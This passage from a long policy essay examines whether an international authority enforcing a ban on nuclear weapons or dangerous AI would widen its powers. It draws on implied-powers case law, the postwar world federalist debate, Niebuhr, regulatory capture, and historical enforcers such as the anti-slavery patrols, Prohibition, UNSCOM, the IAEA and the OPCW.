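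Abolition would not necessarily remove countries' reasons for wanting nuclear weapons. Perkovich and colleagues ask how Pakistan could then trust a much larger India, or how Estonians would feel about relying on a non-nuclear NATO for protection from Russia. Countries like these may fear a conventional invasion more than a secret bomb. An authority that dealt only with nuclear weapons would not protect them from invasion, so they might refuse to disarm without a wider guarantee. Baruch said in 1946 that before a country gave up any "winning weapons", it would need protection against other weapons too, and perhaps "against war itself".

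A nuclear ban could therefore require superior force to protect weaker states rather than to catch violators. Those states would join only if someone protected them from stronger neighbours, which a force that could only bomb enrichment plants couldn't do. An alliance might be enough, or a regional settlement that resolved the dispute. But if members insisted on a central guarantee against every possible invader, they would need something like the Peace Force of 1961.

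Perkovich and colleagues also quote former US senator Sam Nunn, who asked how anyone would stop states from remaking nuclear weapons in a crisis. In a war between former nuclear powers, each might expect the other to rebuild first. A central force could stop them only if it arrived before either side had a usable bomb, and it would face two armies already at war. Superior force looks most necessary in this case, and fairly modest peacetime preparations would not be enough.

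A ban is much easier to enforce if the only states willing to break it are small or poor, because several existing powers can already overwhelm them and no new force is needed. A new force is also unnecessary if a violation gives a state little lasting advantage, because other countries can impose trade sanctions and wait. The enforcer's need for superior strength grows as the violation becomes more decisive, the violator becomes stronger and the time to respond gets shorter. Outsiders have many chances to interfere with a slow project that depends on a few large, fragile buildings, but almost none to interfere with a hidden stockpile of finished weapons.

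A ban on dangerous AI combines features of both. Training that needs large data centres is slow and vulnerable enough that a strike or power cut could delay it, at least until better algorithms reduce the number of chips it needs. But the countries most able to break out, the United States and China, have nuclear weapons, and no conventional force could safely overpower either of them. If the enforcer had to be stronger than every state, it would first need to disarm them, so the AI ban would also depend on nuclear abolition and all the guarantees that weaker countries would demand. Alternatively, the two governments could comply because they fear a race, as in Carlsmith's example.

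## Why powers gained for one purpose may be used for others

Suppose some body acquires the means to enforce a ban. Anyone can check premise 4, that those means can serve other ends, by looking at the body's equipment, staff and legal powers. Premise 5 is a prediction about people, so supporting it requires explaining why somebody would want to widen the body's work and why nobody would stop them. Critics offer several reasons, and it matters whether each would apply under almost any charter or only if something else went wrong.

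### Means that suit other ends

Enforcing a ban requires staff and equipment, and acquiring them is the expensive part. Once they are in place, using them for something else may cost very little. A government that would never pay for a worldwide eavesdropping system to monitor its critics might still use one that had already been built to enforce the ban.

How cheap the second use is varies a great deal from one means to another.

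| Means | Use under the ban | Other uses without new equipment | What the holder would still lack | Whether outsiders would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | Seizing an illegal plant | Seizing a port, a ministry or a broadcaster | Knowledge of whom to arrest, and officials to run what it seized | Almost at once |
| Communications-intercept service | Finding secret orders for parts | Reading the messages of politicians, reporters and trade negotiators | Anyone to act on what it learned | Perhaps never |
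| Register of AI chips | Showing who owns the chips and where they are | Taxing the owners, spying on firms' plans, choosing targets for air strikes | Power to enter the buildings or switch off the chips | Only if someone acted on the data or leaked it |
| Uranium assay laboratory | Measuring how enriched a sample is | Tracing smuggled ore, settling a dispute between mining companies | Nearly everything | Probably, but it would hardly matter |

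The army could do the most damage, but the intercept service is easier to misuse. It has to collect messages from people it does not yet suspect, because it cannot tell a hidden violator from anyone else until somebody reads the right message. The software that searches those messages for a centrifuge part can also search them for an opposition leader's name. A few analysts could run that search in an afternoon, while a coup takes thousands of soldiers, some of whom may refuse.

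The register seems harmless by itself, but it would be much more powerful if combined with the remote switch that Scher and colleagues suggest for AI chips. Similarly, a single body that can both identify people through surveillance and arrest them is more dangerous than a listening service and an army that can each do only one of these things. Critics who examine an authority's powers one at a time may therefore underestimate how dangerous it is.

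None of this shows that anyone will misuse the means. Nearly every national army could seize its country's parliament, but in most years hardly any try. Some uses outside the ban are also welcome. The sensor network that detects nuclear tests also supplies data to tsunami warning centres, and few people would want to stop that. Versatile means make expansion possible, and they make it tempting when the new uses are secret and need few resources, but premise 5 needs further support.

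### Powers that courts read into a charter

No treaty can list everything its officers will need to do. Eventually they take a step the text does not mention, someone objects, and a court has to decide whether the stated powers or duties imply the power to take that step.

The classic American case is *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). Congress chartered a national bank, Maryland taxed it, and James McCulloch, the cashier of the Baltimore branch, refused to pay. The US Constitution does not mention banks. But Chief Justice John Marshall, writing for a unanimous Supreme Court, reasoned that it gives Congress large tasks, such as collecting taxes, borrowing money and maintaining armies, and that the framers must have wanted Congress to have workable means of carrying them out. The Constitution also lets Congress pass laws "necessary and proper" for its tasks. Maryland's lawyers argued that "necessary"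 meant indispensable, but Marshall read it as closer to useful. He held that the end must be legitimate and within the scope of the Constitution, and the means must be appropriate, "plainly adapted to that end" and not prohibited.

Marshall also said that Congress could not use a granted power as a "pretext" for pursuing an end the Constitution had not entrusted to it, and that the Court would strike down a law that did so. But if a law really served a granted end, the judges would not ask how necessary it was. They also ruled that Maryland could not tax the bank, since a state able to tax it could destroy it. A world authority with the same protection could open offices that the host country could not tax.

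*Time* gave a hypothetical example of where such reasoning might lead on a world scale. A global government with the power to regulate commerce between nations might internationalise the Panama Canal, then send bombers and battleships to make sure that the Americans left. Because ships have to pass through the canal, a court using Marshall's test could uphold the seizure as a means of regulating commerce, without inventing a new purpose.

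The International Court of Justice faced a similar question after gunmen in Jerusalem killed Count Folke Bernadotte, the United Nations mediator in Palestine, in September 1948. The General Assembly asked whether the UN could itself claim compensation from the government responsible, a question the UN Charter did not cover. In its *Reparation for Injuries* opinion (1949), the Court answered that the UN could claim for its own losses and, by eleven votes to four, for the victim's. It reasoned that the UN must have, by necessary implication, the powers "essential to the performance of its duties".

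The Court added that the UN was not a state, still less a "super-State", and that its rights depended on its purposes and functions. But it said that those purposes and functions could be implied as well as stated, and could develop in practice. Judge Green Hackworth argued in dissent that a court should infer a new power only from another power that the Charter expressly grants. His rule would have been much stricter, because a power to inspect reactors implies only a few other powers, such as a power to hire inspectors, while a duty to keep the peace can imply almost any number.

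"Essential" sounds like a stricter standard than Marshall's, but the two are nearly the same for a ban that must never be broken. Suppose the authority enforcing a ban wants to open private letters. If the world could survive an occasional violation, a judge might say that factory visits are enough. If the world could not survive even one, the authority's lawyers could argue that any gap in detection is intolerable, so every power that narrows it is essential. Their best argument would be the extreme danger in premise 1, which is also the reason for creating the authority.

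Still, both courts expanded the means available without expanding the purposes they served. In 1996 the International Court showed that it could confine a specialised body to its field. The World Health Organization had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. The Court refused to answer, by eleven votes to three. The organisation could deal with the health effects of a nuclear explosion, the judges said, but those effects did not depend on whether the explosion was legal. Drafters can also limit implied powers in advance by allowing only powers "expressly" granted. America's Articles of Confederation had used that word, and Marshall thought the framers of the Tenth Amendment left it out because of the trouble it had caused.

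This growth matters more if it is hard to reverse. Suppose an authority has a 2 per cent chance each year of gaining a particular power its founders did not intend. Over 50 years, the chance that it gains the power at least once is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). If its members then have a 10 per cent chance each year of taking the power back, in the long run the authority will hold it about a sixth of the time (0.02 ÷ 0.12). If their chance is 0.5 per cent, the authority will hold it 80 per cent of the time (0.02 ÷ 0.025). Judicial growth is probably closer to the second case, because later judges tend to follow earlier ones and amending a treaty usually takes the agreement of many governments.

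An authority with broad duties and a court that can interpret them is therefore likely to gain powers its founders did not list. The cases give much less reason to expect it to take on new purposes, unless its charter states the original purpose so loosely ("security", for example) that nearly anything fits.

### From the weapon to the textbook

Enforcers can also widen a ban without help from judges. A ban on owning a weapon is hard to enforce if people may legally own all its parts or ingredients, so enforcers ask to control those too. Some ingredients have ordinary uses, so enforcers need licences and records of buyers. American pharmacists, for example, have to ask for identification from people who buy certain cold remedies, because the pills contain an ingredient of methamphetamine. If someone finds a substitute for a controlled ingredient, or a way to use less of it, enforcers want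 to monitor research as well. They then want to control publication, because researchers learn from one another's papers and lectures. Scher and colleagues would include all of these steps in their AI treaty from the beginning.

This sequence can happen without anyone wanting power, because at each step an honest official sees people getting around the existing rule and proposes the obvious remedy.

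If the forbidden thing is dangerous enough, it is hard to say when the official enforcing the ban should stop adding restrictions. Suppose it would kill all 8 billion people alive, and a new restriction would cut the yearly chance of this by one in a million. On average the restriction would save 8,000 lives a year, and most governments would accept a lot of inconvenience for that. A further restriction with a tenth of the effect would still save 800. An official who counts only the danger the ban is meant to prevent will find nearly every restriction worth having.

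An official considering a restriction should also count dangers other than the one it is meant to prevent. A restriction that raised the yearly chance of a permanent tyranny by one in a million might do as much harm as good. Some restrictions also add almost no protection. If nobody can get uranium, for example, burning physics textbooks reduces the danger by practically nothing. Enforcement is therefore likely to spread to nearby conduct when the necessary ingredients are common or poorly controlled, and much less likely to spread when access to an essential ingredient is reliably blocked.

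This kind of growth usually stays close to the agency's original subject. Licensing chemists gives an agency no reason to set tariffs. Control over publication is more worrying, because it can protect the agency from its critics. Suppose a reporter discovers that inspectors have overlooked three illegal sites. The agency could truthfully say that publishing the details would show other violators how to hide. But if it can stop the article for that reason, it can also conceal its own incompetence, and the governments that are supposed to supervise it will know less the next time it asks for more powers.

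### The quarrel among the world federalists

After 1945, Americans who wanted a world government disagreed about whether it could confine itself to preventing war. Historians call the two camps minimalists and maximalists. According to Joseph Baratta's *The Politics of World Federation* (2004), Grenville Clark, a Wall Street lawyer and the leading minimalist, argued that nations would accept only minimal powers at first, and that amendments could add more as the federation proved trustworthy.

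Thomas Finletter, whose legal definition of limited government Herbert Briggs had criticised, proposed in a 1948 lecture at Dartmouth College that the United Nations enforce laws against aggression and excess armaments and nothing else. There would be no veto, and the UN's force would be stronger than that of any nation "or likely combination of nation states". Its court would try individuals rather than governments, so if someone in New Mexico were making atomic bombs, the UN would arrest him.

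Like the army with a one-line charter, this government would have been limited only in its mandate, and Finletter did not expect the mandate to stay small forever. He thought it hopeless to ask for control over immigration and tariffs in 1948, but said that the world might evolve towards it. The minimalists partly agreed with their critics that the mandate could grow, though they thought the government would earn that growth by behaving well.

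The maximalists gathered around the Committee to Frame a World Constitution. Its president was Robert Hutchins, who headed the University of Chicago, and its secretary was G. A. Borgese, a professor of literature there. Its members planned it soon after Hiroshima and met ten times between November 1945 and October 1946, according to a note in The Great Ideas Online's *The Making of World Government* (2023). In a radio discussion reprinted there, three members rejected the limited plan outright (Adler, Borgese and Tugwell 2007). Borgese said that a government which only prevented war could at best be "a world police state", with police but without justice or law. The philosopher Mortimer Adler thought such a government might come into being but could not last long with so negative an aim.

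Suppose, for example, one country dams a river and its neighbour downstream runs short of water. Today the neighbour can threaten war. A world force that enforced a ban on war would remove this threat but leave the dam, so in practice it would protect whichever country was ahead when the ban began. The neighbour would accept this only if it had some other remedy, such as a court. The court would need a law about rivers, which somebody would have to pass, and if the remedy were a new reservoir, somebody would have to pay for it.

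The Chicago committee applied this reasoning broadly. Baratta writes that, besides keeping the peace, its world government would have regulated trade and migration, supervised communications and transport, levied taxes, issued money, planned economic development and overseen changes to borders. Rexford Tugwell, an economist on the committee, also wanted a planning body. Adler added that if states gave up only atomic bombs and kept their ordinary armies, they would also keep their diplomats and foreign policies, and the world would be in the same position as before.

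Borgese argued that only Americans feared the new weapons and little else. Most other countries were exposed to destruction of every kind, so a ban on atomic weapons alone would look to them like free insurance for America, and they would want something in return. Tugwell argued that a full world government would be easier to get than a limited one, because people would support what they most wanted. That seems optimistic, since the American citizen Time described did not want a world government that taxed him heavily and spent the money wherever it pleased.

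The maximalist argument is incomplete evidence for the expansion claim, because a government that cannot last without providing justice may collapse instead of taking on more tasks. Baratta thinks most federations drift towards becoming unitary states, but he also counts eight failed attempts at federation, including the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, and several unitary states that have decentralised.

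The argument also depends on the assumption that whoever forbids the fighting must settle the quarrel. The two countries could instead take their dispute over the dam to an arbitrator, and the world force would only stop armies. This works as long as the losing side accepts the ruling. If the country with the dam ignores the ruling, the force will have to either enforce it or keep protecting that country from attack.

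So a ban on war would probably draw its enforcer into other disputes, while a ban on one weapon or technology would do so much less. Under the narrower ban, the most likely pressure would come from countries that gave up their own nuclear industry or advanced AI and wanted a share of the benefits. The authority might have to divide those benefits, as with the electricity under the 1946 plan. This would add real work, but far less than the Chicago committee's list.

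### Niebuhr on force and community

The American Protestant theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, an influential writer on foreign policy, thought neither camp could get what it wanted by writing a constitution. In a 1942 essay, republished by the magazine Providence in 2017, he complained that planners imagined a central pool of power "without asking what tributaries are to fill the pool". According to Robin Lovin's *Grand Illusions and Modest Proposal*, Niebuhr argued in 1946 that every human community had held together for a long time before anyone consciously tried to alter or extend it.

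Reinhold Niebuhr argued most fully in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949) that a government's authority "is not primarily the authority of law nor the authority of force" but that of the community itself. Richard Hoskins's *Reinhold Niebuhr and International Society* (2016) quotes the passage and explains Niebuhr's reasoning. Technology had made nations depend on one another without making them trust one another, and law can only define and improve what shared life has already established. Niebuhr compared the police to an arm of the community's body, saying that the arm cannot put the body back together if the body is in pieces.

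An enforcer that few people regard as legitimate needs far more force to carry out the same mandate, because fewer people will comply willingly. Suppose, for illustration, that one officer can control 100 people who refuse to obey. If 99 per cent of 8 billion people comply willingly, controlling the remaining 80 million takes 800,000 officers. If only 90 per cent comply, it takes 8 million officers. Niebuhr thought a world government would probably result in a tyranny that nobody could escape.

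But Niebuhr's argument also gives some reason to doubt that a distrusted enforcer could expand very far. Each new task would provoke more resistance, and the enforcer would have to find more officers to deal with it. Expansion would be easier where people trusted the enforcer, but then more of them would have agreed to it. His argument therefore supports the fear that an enforcer would be harsh better than the fear that it would keep growing.

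Niebuhr's argument is stronger against a general government than against a single ban. People can agree that they do not want to die in a nuclear war without agreeing on much else, and Niebuhr himself allowed in a 1946 essay that a "lash of fear" could push nations together. Lovin points out that in the same essay he raised the possibility of handing the dangerous knowledge of the bomb to "some kind of world judicatory", a much more limited proposal than world government. The churchman Richard Fagley concluded, more hopefully, that people should work for world government and world community together.

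### Capture

So far the people running the authority have mostly been trying to do their job, but someone else may take it over, or its staff may start running it for their own benefit.

A government could use the authority's powers for its own purposes without giving an order. Suppose one country pays 40 per cent of the authority's budget and supplies most of its satellite photographs. It can choose whom the inspectors investigate by choosing which photographs to pass on. It can also delay its payments when it dislikes a finding, and lend the authority experts who expect to return to their old ministry. The authority depends more on each country with the necessary skills when there are fewer of them.

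A faction might capture the authority while sincerely believing it was saving the world. In *The Peril and Promise of World Community*, an essay on Niebuhr, Jeremy Sabella describes how readily people convince themselves that their own nation, party or ideology is entitled to security to the detriment of others. An official who believes that only one side can be trusted with a dangerous technology may enforce the ban strictly against everyone else and consider this prudent.

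The staff also have a less obvious advantage because outsiders can hardly tell whether they are doing well. A year without any known violations may mean that the inspectors deterred everyone, that they missed something, or that nobody was trying. The director can cite either of the first two explanations to ask for more money, and only the staff have the files that might support the third.

There are good reasons to doubt that regulatory capture usually leads to wider power. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to acquire regulation and use it to keep out competitors. On his account, a captured AI authority would go easy on a few large companies and hard on their rivals. That would be an abuse of its power, but it would not move the authority towards governing the world. The political scientist James Q. Wilson also observed that agencies often turn down new tasks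 to protect their independence and reputation, as J. Edgar Hoover did when he kept the FBI out of drug enforcement for years.

Other governments would also resist capture. If Russia concluded that the United States controlled an inspectorate, it could expel the inspectors and stop paying, which would make the inspectorate much less useful to the United States. Attempts at capture are very likely wherever an authority has something worth capturing, but their success depends on who can still refuse to cooperate. Most governments can refuse an inspectorate that has no troops, but if the authority commands a force that no country can resist, a government that objects to whoever has taken control may have no practical way to leave.

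## What happened to bodies that enforced a single ban

No international body has enforced a single ban with its own army, so predictions of how one would behave have to rely on partial cases. The closest are a navy that policed the slave trade, a national police bureau that hunted bootleggers, and three international inspectorates with no troops. In the first two cases and one of the inspectorates, somebody used the means of enforcement for other purposes. The other two inspectorates have stayed close to their original subjects for decades, but both have failed to stop serious violations.

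### The Royal Navy and the slave trade

Britain banned its own slave trade in 1807, when British ships were carrying about half of the slaves who crossed the Atlantic, and spent the next sixty years trying to stop other countries' slave trades. The Royal Navy's West Africa Squadron came closest to being a single-purpose authority. It operated from 1819 to 1869 and had virtually no mission other than suppressing the trade, according to *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999). Other squadrons patrolled the Caribbean and the coast of South America, and Britain supplied nearly all the ships.

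Britain's naval superiority was not enough to stop the slave trade, because in peacetime a warship had no right to search another country's merchant vessels. From 1817 Britain made treaties with Portugal, Spain, the Netherlands and later other countries that let British officers search suspected slave ships. The officers took captured ships to mixed courts in places such as Sierra Leone and Havana, with one British judge and one from the other country. If the two disagreed, they drew lots to choose which country's arbitrator would decide. The courts could free the captives and confiscate the ship but could not punish the crew. Over about half a century they heard more than 600 cases and freed almost 80,000 people.

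Slavers usually responded by changing flags. Britain never obtained search treaties with every maritime country, and the United States, which had banned slave imports in 1808, did almost nothing until 1862 to stop traders from using its flag. Between 1811 and 1850 traders still shipped about 2.1 million people across the Atlantic, an average of 525,000 a decade. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), the campaign occupied more than 14 per cent of the fleet at its peak around 1850, and the patrols captured some 1,600 ships and freed some 150,000 people in total.

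About 5,000 British people died in the campaign against the slave trade, mostly of disease. Kaufmann and Pape put the economic cost at 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years, but the patrols, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05 per cent of national income. Most of the rest came from lost business, such as selling supplies to slave traders, and from higher sugar prices. Enforcing the ban was therefore cheap compared with obeying it, at least for a country that already had the world's largest navy.

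Britain did much better when it coerced governments than when it chased ships. In 1839 Parliament authorised the navy to search Portuguese ships without Portugal's consent, and in 1845 it did the same for Brazilian ships. In 1850 British warships attacked slavers inside Brazilian harbours, in what Kaufmann and Pape call a short war, and Brazil began to enforce its own ban that year. Cuba followed in 1867, also under British pressure. Kaufmann and Pape credit direct British efforts with ending about 80 per cent of the trade. Marginal Revolution rates the patrols as modestly successful at best and Brazil's law as the decisive step. These judgments are compatible because British coercion was one reason Brazil acted.

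This gives some support to the necessity claim, because the ban began to hold only when a stronger state forced weaker ones to comply. But Britain was stronger from the start, and for more than thirty years it hesitated to override other countries' rights at sea. It was strong enough to coerce Brazil, but it never tried to coerce France or the United States in the same way and had to let these larger maritime powers decide for themselves. There was a war scare with the United States in 1841, and British searches angered the French so much that Britain had to suspend its search agreement with them in 1845. France ended slavery in its colonies in 1848 by its own decision.

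French and American observers suspected that Britain's anti-slavery patrols were a cover for controlling ocean trade. Kaufmann and Pape find little to support this. The naval bases Britain acquired in West Africa were thousands of miles from its valuable trade routes and had almost no use except against slavers.

Lagos, in present-day Nigeria, was different. In 1851 British warships bombarded the town, drove out its ruler, Kosoko, and restored his uncle Akitoye, who promised to end the slave trade there. Ten years later British officials pressed Akitoye's son into signing the kingdom away, and Lagos became a colony. They still gave the slave trade as a reason, but by then they also wanted to protect a growing trade in palm oil. Lagos was the first of the bases with much economic potential. In the 1880s, when European powers divided up Africa, bases like these became potential coaling stations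 and entry points to the interior. Kaufmann and Pape argue that nobody could have foreseen this in 1807 or even in 1860.

If they are right, the bases fit the expansion claim even though nobody planned the expansion. Britain built up its presence on the coast to suppress the slave trade, and a later generation used it for another purpose after the trade had ended. But Britain also annexed much of Asia and Africa where it had no slave trade to suppress, so it might well have taken Lagos anyway.

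The idea of armed enforcement may have spread further than the bases did. *In the Cause of Humanity* (2021), Fabian Klose's history of humanitarian intervention, traces how the slave-trade treaties established that states could enforce a humanitarian norm by military means. It argues that abolitionism then became a guiding norm for "civilisational" action by European powers for the rest of the century. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention*, a more critical study of the campaign, concludes that liberals should use force sparingly and look harder for alternatives.

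### Alcohol, drugs and the federal police

From January 1920 until December 1933 the US Constitution banned the manufacture, sale and transport of alcoholic drink. Congress gave enforcement to a new agency in the Treasury, which started with some 1,500 agents, according to The Nation's *America's Long Hangover*. Its staff peaked at 4,300, according to *Bureau of Prohibition U.S. Department of Treasury 1927-1930*, a short history by ATF, a successor agency. That was about one employee for every 28,000 Americans, so local police had to do much of the enforcement.

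Drinking fell at first under Prohibition. Thornton (1991), a critic of the ban, dates the low point to 1921 and thinks consumption would probably have passed its earlier level even if the ban had continued. As the ban became less effective, the enforcement agency's annual budget roughly tripled, from $4.4 million to $13.4 million, which is what one would expect if officials treat each failure as a reason for more enforcement.

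The Harvard historian Lisa McGirr argues in *The War on Alcohol* that Prohibition produced a lasting federal system of policing and prisons. *Racism Runs Dry* (Garb, 2017), a review of the book, reports that law-enforcement spending across the country rose nearly fivefold between 1920 and 1930 and that the average federal prison population tripled. In 1930 President Herbert Hoover obtained money for new federal prisons and set up a bureau to run them. J. Edgar Hoover used public alarm about gangsters to enlarge the agency he led, which became the FBI. Its agents infiltrated private organisations, including the Ku Klux Klan and the Communist Party.

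The courts widened federal power too. Agents investigating Roy Olmstead, a Seattle bootlegger, tapped his telephone lines without a warrant, and in 1928 the Supreme Court ruled five to four that this was constitutional. Federal agents could rely on the ruling in any investigation, not just those involving alcohol, and it stood until 1967. The legal scholar Robert Post argues in *Federalism, Positive Law, and the Emergence of the American Administrative State* that Prohibition forced judges to rethink both the limits of national power and the law of searches.

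Some business leaders who campaigned for repeal had warned that Prohibition would lead to more federal power in other fields. McGirr thinks they were right. In Balkinization's *An Experiment in Federal Centralization* (2024), she argues that Prohibition made federal authority more visible and that even its harshest critics tried to redirect this power to other ends during the Great Depression. But she says federal power grew mainly in crime control, policing and surveillance. The agencies that regulated banks and farm prices in the 1930s were probably much more a result of the Depression than of Prohibition.

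It is hard to say how much Prohibition contributed to the growth in policing. In 1934, after repeal, Congress responded to kidnappings and bank robberies by giving FBI agents the power to carry guns and make arrests. Criminals with cars could cross state lines whether or not alcohol was legal, so some national police force would probably have developed without Prohibition. McGirr's argument is most convincing where she traces people and methods from one agency to another. Harry Anslinger, for example, took the Prohibition Bureau's approach with him when he left in 1930 to run the new Federal Bureau of Narcotics.

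After repeal, the government folded what remained of the Prohibition Bureau into a Treasury unit that taxed legal liquor. But the prisons, the court rulings, the trained officers and the public's expectation that Washington would deal with crime all outlasted the Bureau. Abolishing an enforcement body when its ban ends may not remove the powers that others acquired because of it.

There were too few official enforcers, so private groups also enforced Prohibition and used it for their own ends. The Klan offered to rid small towns of bootleggers and presented itself as an arm of the law. By the mid-1920s it had attracted between two and five million members, and its mobs murdered immigrants, Jews, Catholics and black Americans. Garb, following McGirr, attributes much of the Klan's growth to Prohibition.

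International drug control has lasted much longer. Paoli, Greenfield and Reuter show in *Change is Possible* that it has focused almost entirely on supply since its beginnings, but that until 1961 its main principle was regulating the legal trade, not prohibition. A 1912 treaty covered opium, cocaine and a few related drugs. Later treaties extended controls to well over 200 substances, to the chemicals used to make them and to money laundering. The system grew even though the central body that oversees the treaties, the International Narcotics Control Board, has 13 members and no police. Most of the growth in coercion has been in national police forces and in the influence of the United States, which can cut aid to countries that do not cooperate and keeps drug-enforcement offices in more than 60 countries.

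### The weapons inspectors in Iraq

After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its chemical and biological weapons and any missile with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy them, while the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM's inspectors had the right to enter any site without notice, copy any document, take photographs from the air and take samples out of the country. No government would normally agree to this, but Iraq had just lost a war and was under economic sanctions.

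UNSCOM had few resources of its own. According to the United Nations, it spent about $25–30 million a year in cash, and governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much. More than 1,000 people from over 40 countries served on its teams, which had carried out more than 250 missions by the end of 1998.

Iraq hid weapons and documents, so UNSCOM tried to intercept the radio traffic of the people hiding them, who belonged to the same security services that protected Saddam Hussein. Intercepts that could lead to a missile part might also reveal how his guards moved, which was useful to a government that wanted to overthrow him.

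In January 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to gather information on these services, and that this information had helped it choose targets for air strikes the month before. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* summarises the reports and the government's answer. Officials confirmed that they had installed equipment to intercept coded radio messages, and said that UNSCOM had asked for it. They had reportedly passed on what was relevant to disarmament and kept the rest. They argued that UN resolutions called on members to help with intelligence, and that Iraq was to blame for giving the same units both jobs. *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999) reports that officials described the information as a by-product of the inspections.

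In March, the Washington Post published a second, more serious report. UNSCOM had cameras at Iraqi sites, and in 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send the pictures to its headquarters in Baghdad. The Post reported that the technicians had also hidden antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* explains that this operation had nothing to do with banned weapons and that UNSCOM did not know about it. According to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, a White House spokesman said that everything the United States did was to support UNSCOM, but would not comment on whether it had kept the operation secret from UNSCOM. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, and both men who had led UNSCOM denied knowing about it.

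Collecting the radio intercepts did not require UNSCOM to breach its mandate. An inspector could have followed every rule and still produced information that a member state used to choose bombing targets. If the report of hidden antennas was accurate, one member state took control of part of the inspectorate without UNSCOM's leaders noticing. A rule against misuse by UNSCOM's staff would not have prevented either case.

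The reports badly damaged UNSCOM, which had already lost access to Iraq. Russia called for its abolition, and in December 1999 the Security Council replaced it with UNMOVIC. A UN panel had recommended using UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, and UNMOVIC did so, according to its *Basic facts* (2002). The panel also wanted monitoring to be, if anything, more intrusive than before. Its members evidently thought the problem was whom the inspectors worked for rather than how much they could see.

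UNSCOM did better at disarmament than most people believed at the time. After the American-led invasion of 2003, a search team under Charles Duelfer, who had been UNSCOM's deputy head, found no stockpiles of banned weapons. Inspections, sanctions and the threat of force had together disarmed one defeated country, despite the American spying and Iraq's success in hiding documents.

### The atomic inspectorate

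The IAEA has had two tasks since 1957, promoting peaceful atomic energy and checking that nobody diverts it to weapons. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) puts its regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million. Of this, €171.4 million, or 39 per cent of the operating part, pays for verification. The rest goes to work such as reactor safety, cancer treatment and food security. The agency's founding statute already gave it the job of promoting peaceful uses, so this work is not a case of a weapons inspectorate spreading into other fields.

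The IAEA employs around 2,500 people, only a few hundred of whom are inspectors. It reports that in 2024 its inspectors carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations. The American planners of 1946 had expected to need 300 inspectors for a single enrichment plant. The agency needs fewer partly because it uses cameras, seals and laboratory analysis. Its task is also easier than the one the planners had in mind, since it mainly checks whether the material that a state has declared is still where it should be.

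Before 1991 IAEA inspectors rarely looked beyond declared material, and Iraq took advantage of this by running part of a secret bomb programme at Tuwaitha, a complex they visited regularly. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that lets inspectors visit more places at short notice. Inspectors made 183 such visits in 2018, with 24 hours' warning or as little as two, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. The expansion claim predicts this kind of growth, from declared material to undeclared sites, but each state has to agree to it and can change its mind. Iran applied the protocol from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016 to 2021.

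The agency's ordinary agreements with states give it a stronger power, the special inspection, which it has very rarely tried to use. Romania's new government invited one in 1992, after the fall of its dictator. In 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement in which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The agency could only report this to the Security Council. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

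Outsiders discovered several of the worst violations before the International Atomic Energy Agency did. An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002. American and British intelligence uncovered Libya's nuclear programme, which Libya gave up in 2003. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that the agency's inspectors had never seen. Syria let them visit the ruins once and then refused further access, but the agency never demanded a special inspection.

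An inspectorate without force can no longer verify a country's nuclear material once the country, or a war, keeps its inspectors out. By June 2026 inspectors had gone almost a year without access to the Iranian sites attacked in June 2025, and could not verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA (2026) reported to its board that inspectors had stopped all field work in Iran in February because of the military conflict and had since resumed it only at the Bushehr power station.

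The agency's finances are evidence against the idea that an enforcer grows by itself. It gained 20 members in ten years, and the nuclear material under its supervision rose by 24 per cent between 2010 and 2018. Yet members have frozen its budget in cash terms, which cut 3.8 per cent a year from the plan for 2026 and 2027. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026) calls such repeated freezes real cuts. Members had also not paid €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they owed for 2025, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*.

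In June 2026 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency warned that it could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* statement (2026). Governments can therefore restrain an inspectorate without a constitutional court, by paying late. But a few large contributors could also use late payment to stop inspections that most other countries want.

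### The chemical inspectorate

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) comes closer to a single purpose. It has enforced the Chemical Weapons Convention since 1997, with about 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. Its inspectors watched member states destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons. This destruction ended in July 2023, when the United States destroyed the last of its stockpile. The inspectors also check ordinary chemical plants.

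Scher and colleagues would use the convention's challenge inspections for AI. Under the convention, the host has no right to refuse an inspection, and only a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council can stop one, within 12 hours. On paper this is an unusually strong power for an international body, but no government requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A government that requests one has to reveal something about its intelligence, may be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect the other side to retaliate with its own request.

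The OPCW has missed violations by states that claimed to have disarmed. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force used sarin again in 2017. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell, the organisation estimated that more than 100 further sites might have been connected to Syria's chemical weapons programme. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in September 2017. Less than six months later, somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy living in England, with a nerve agent that the Soviet Union had developed in secret. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

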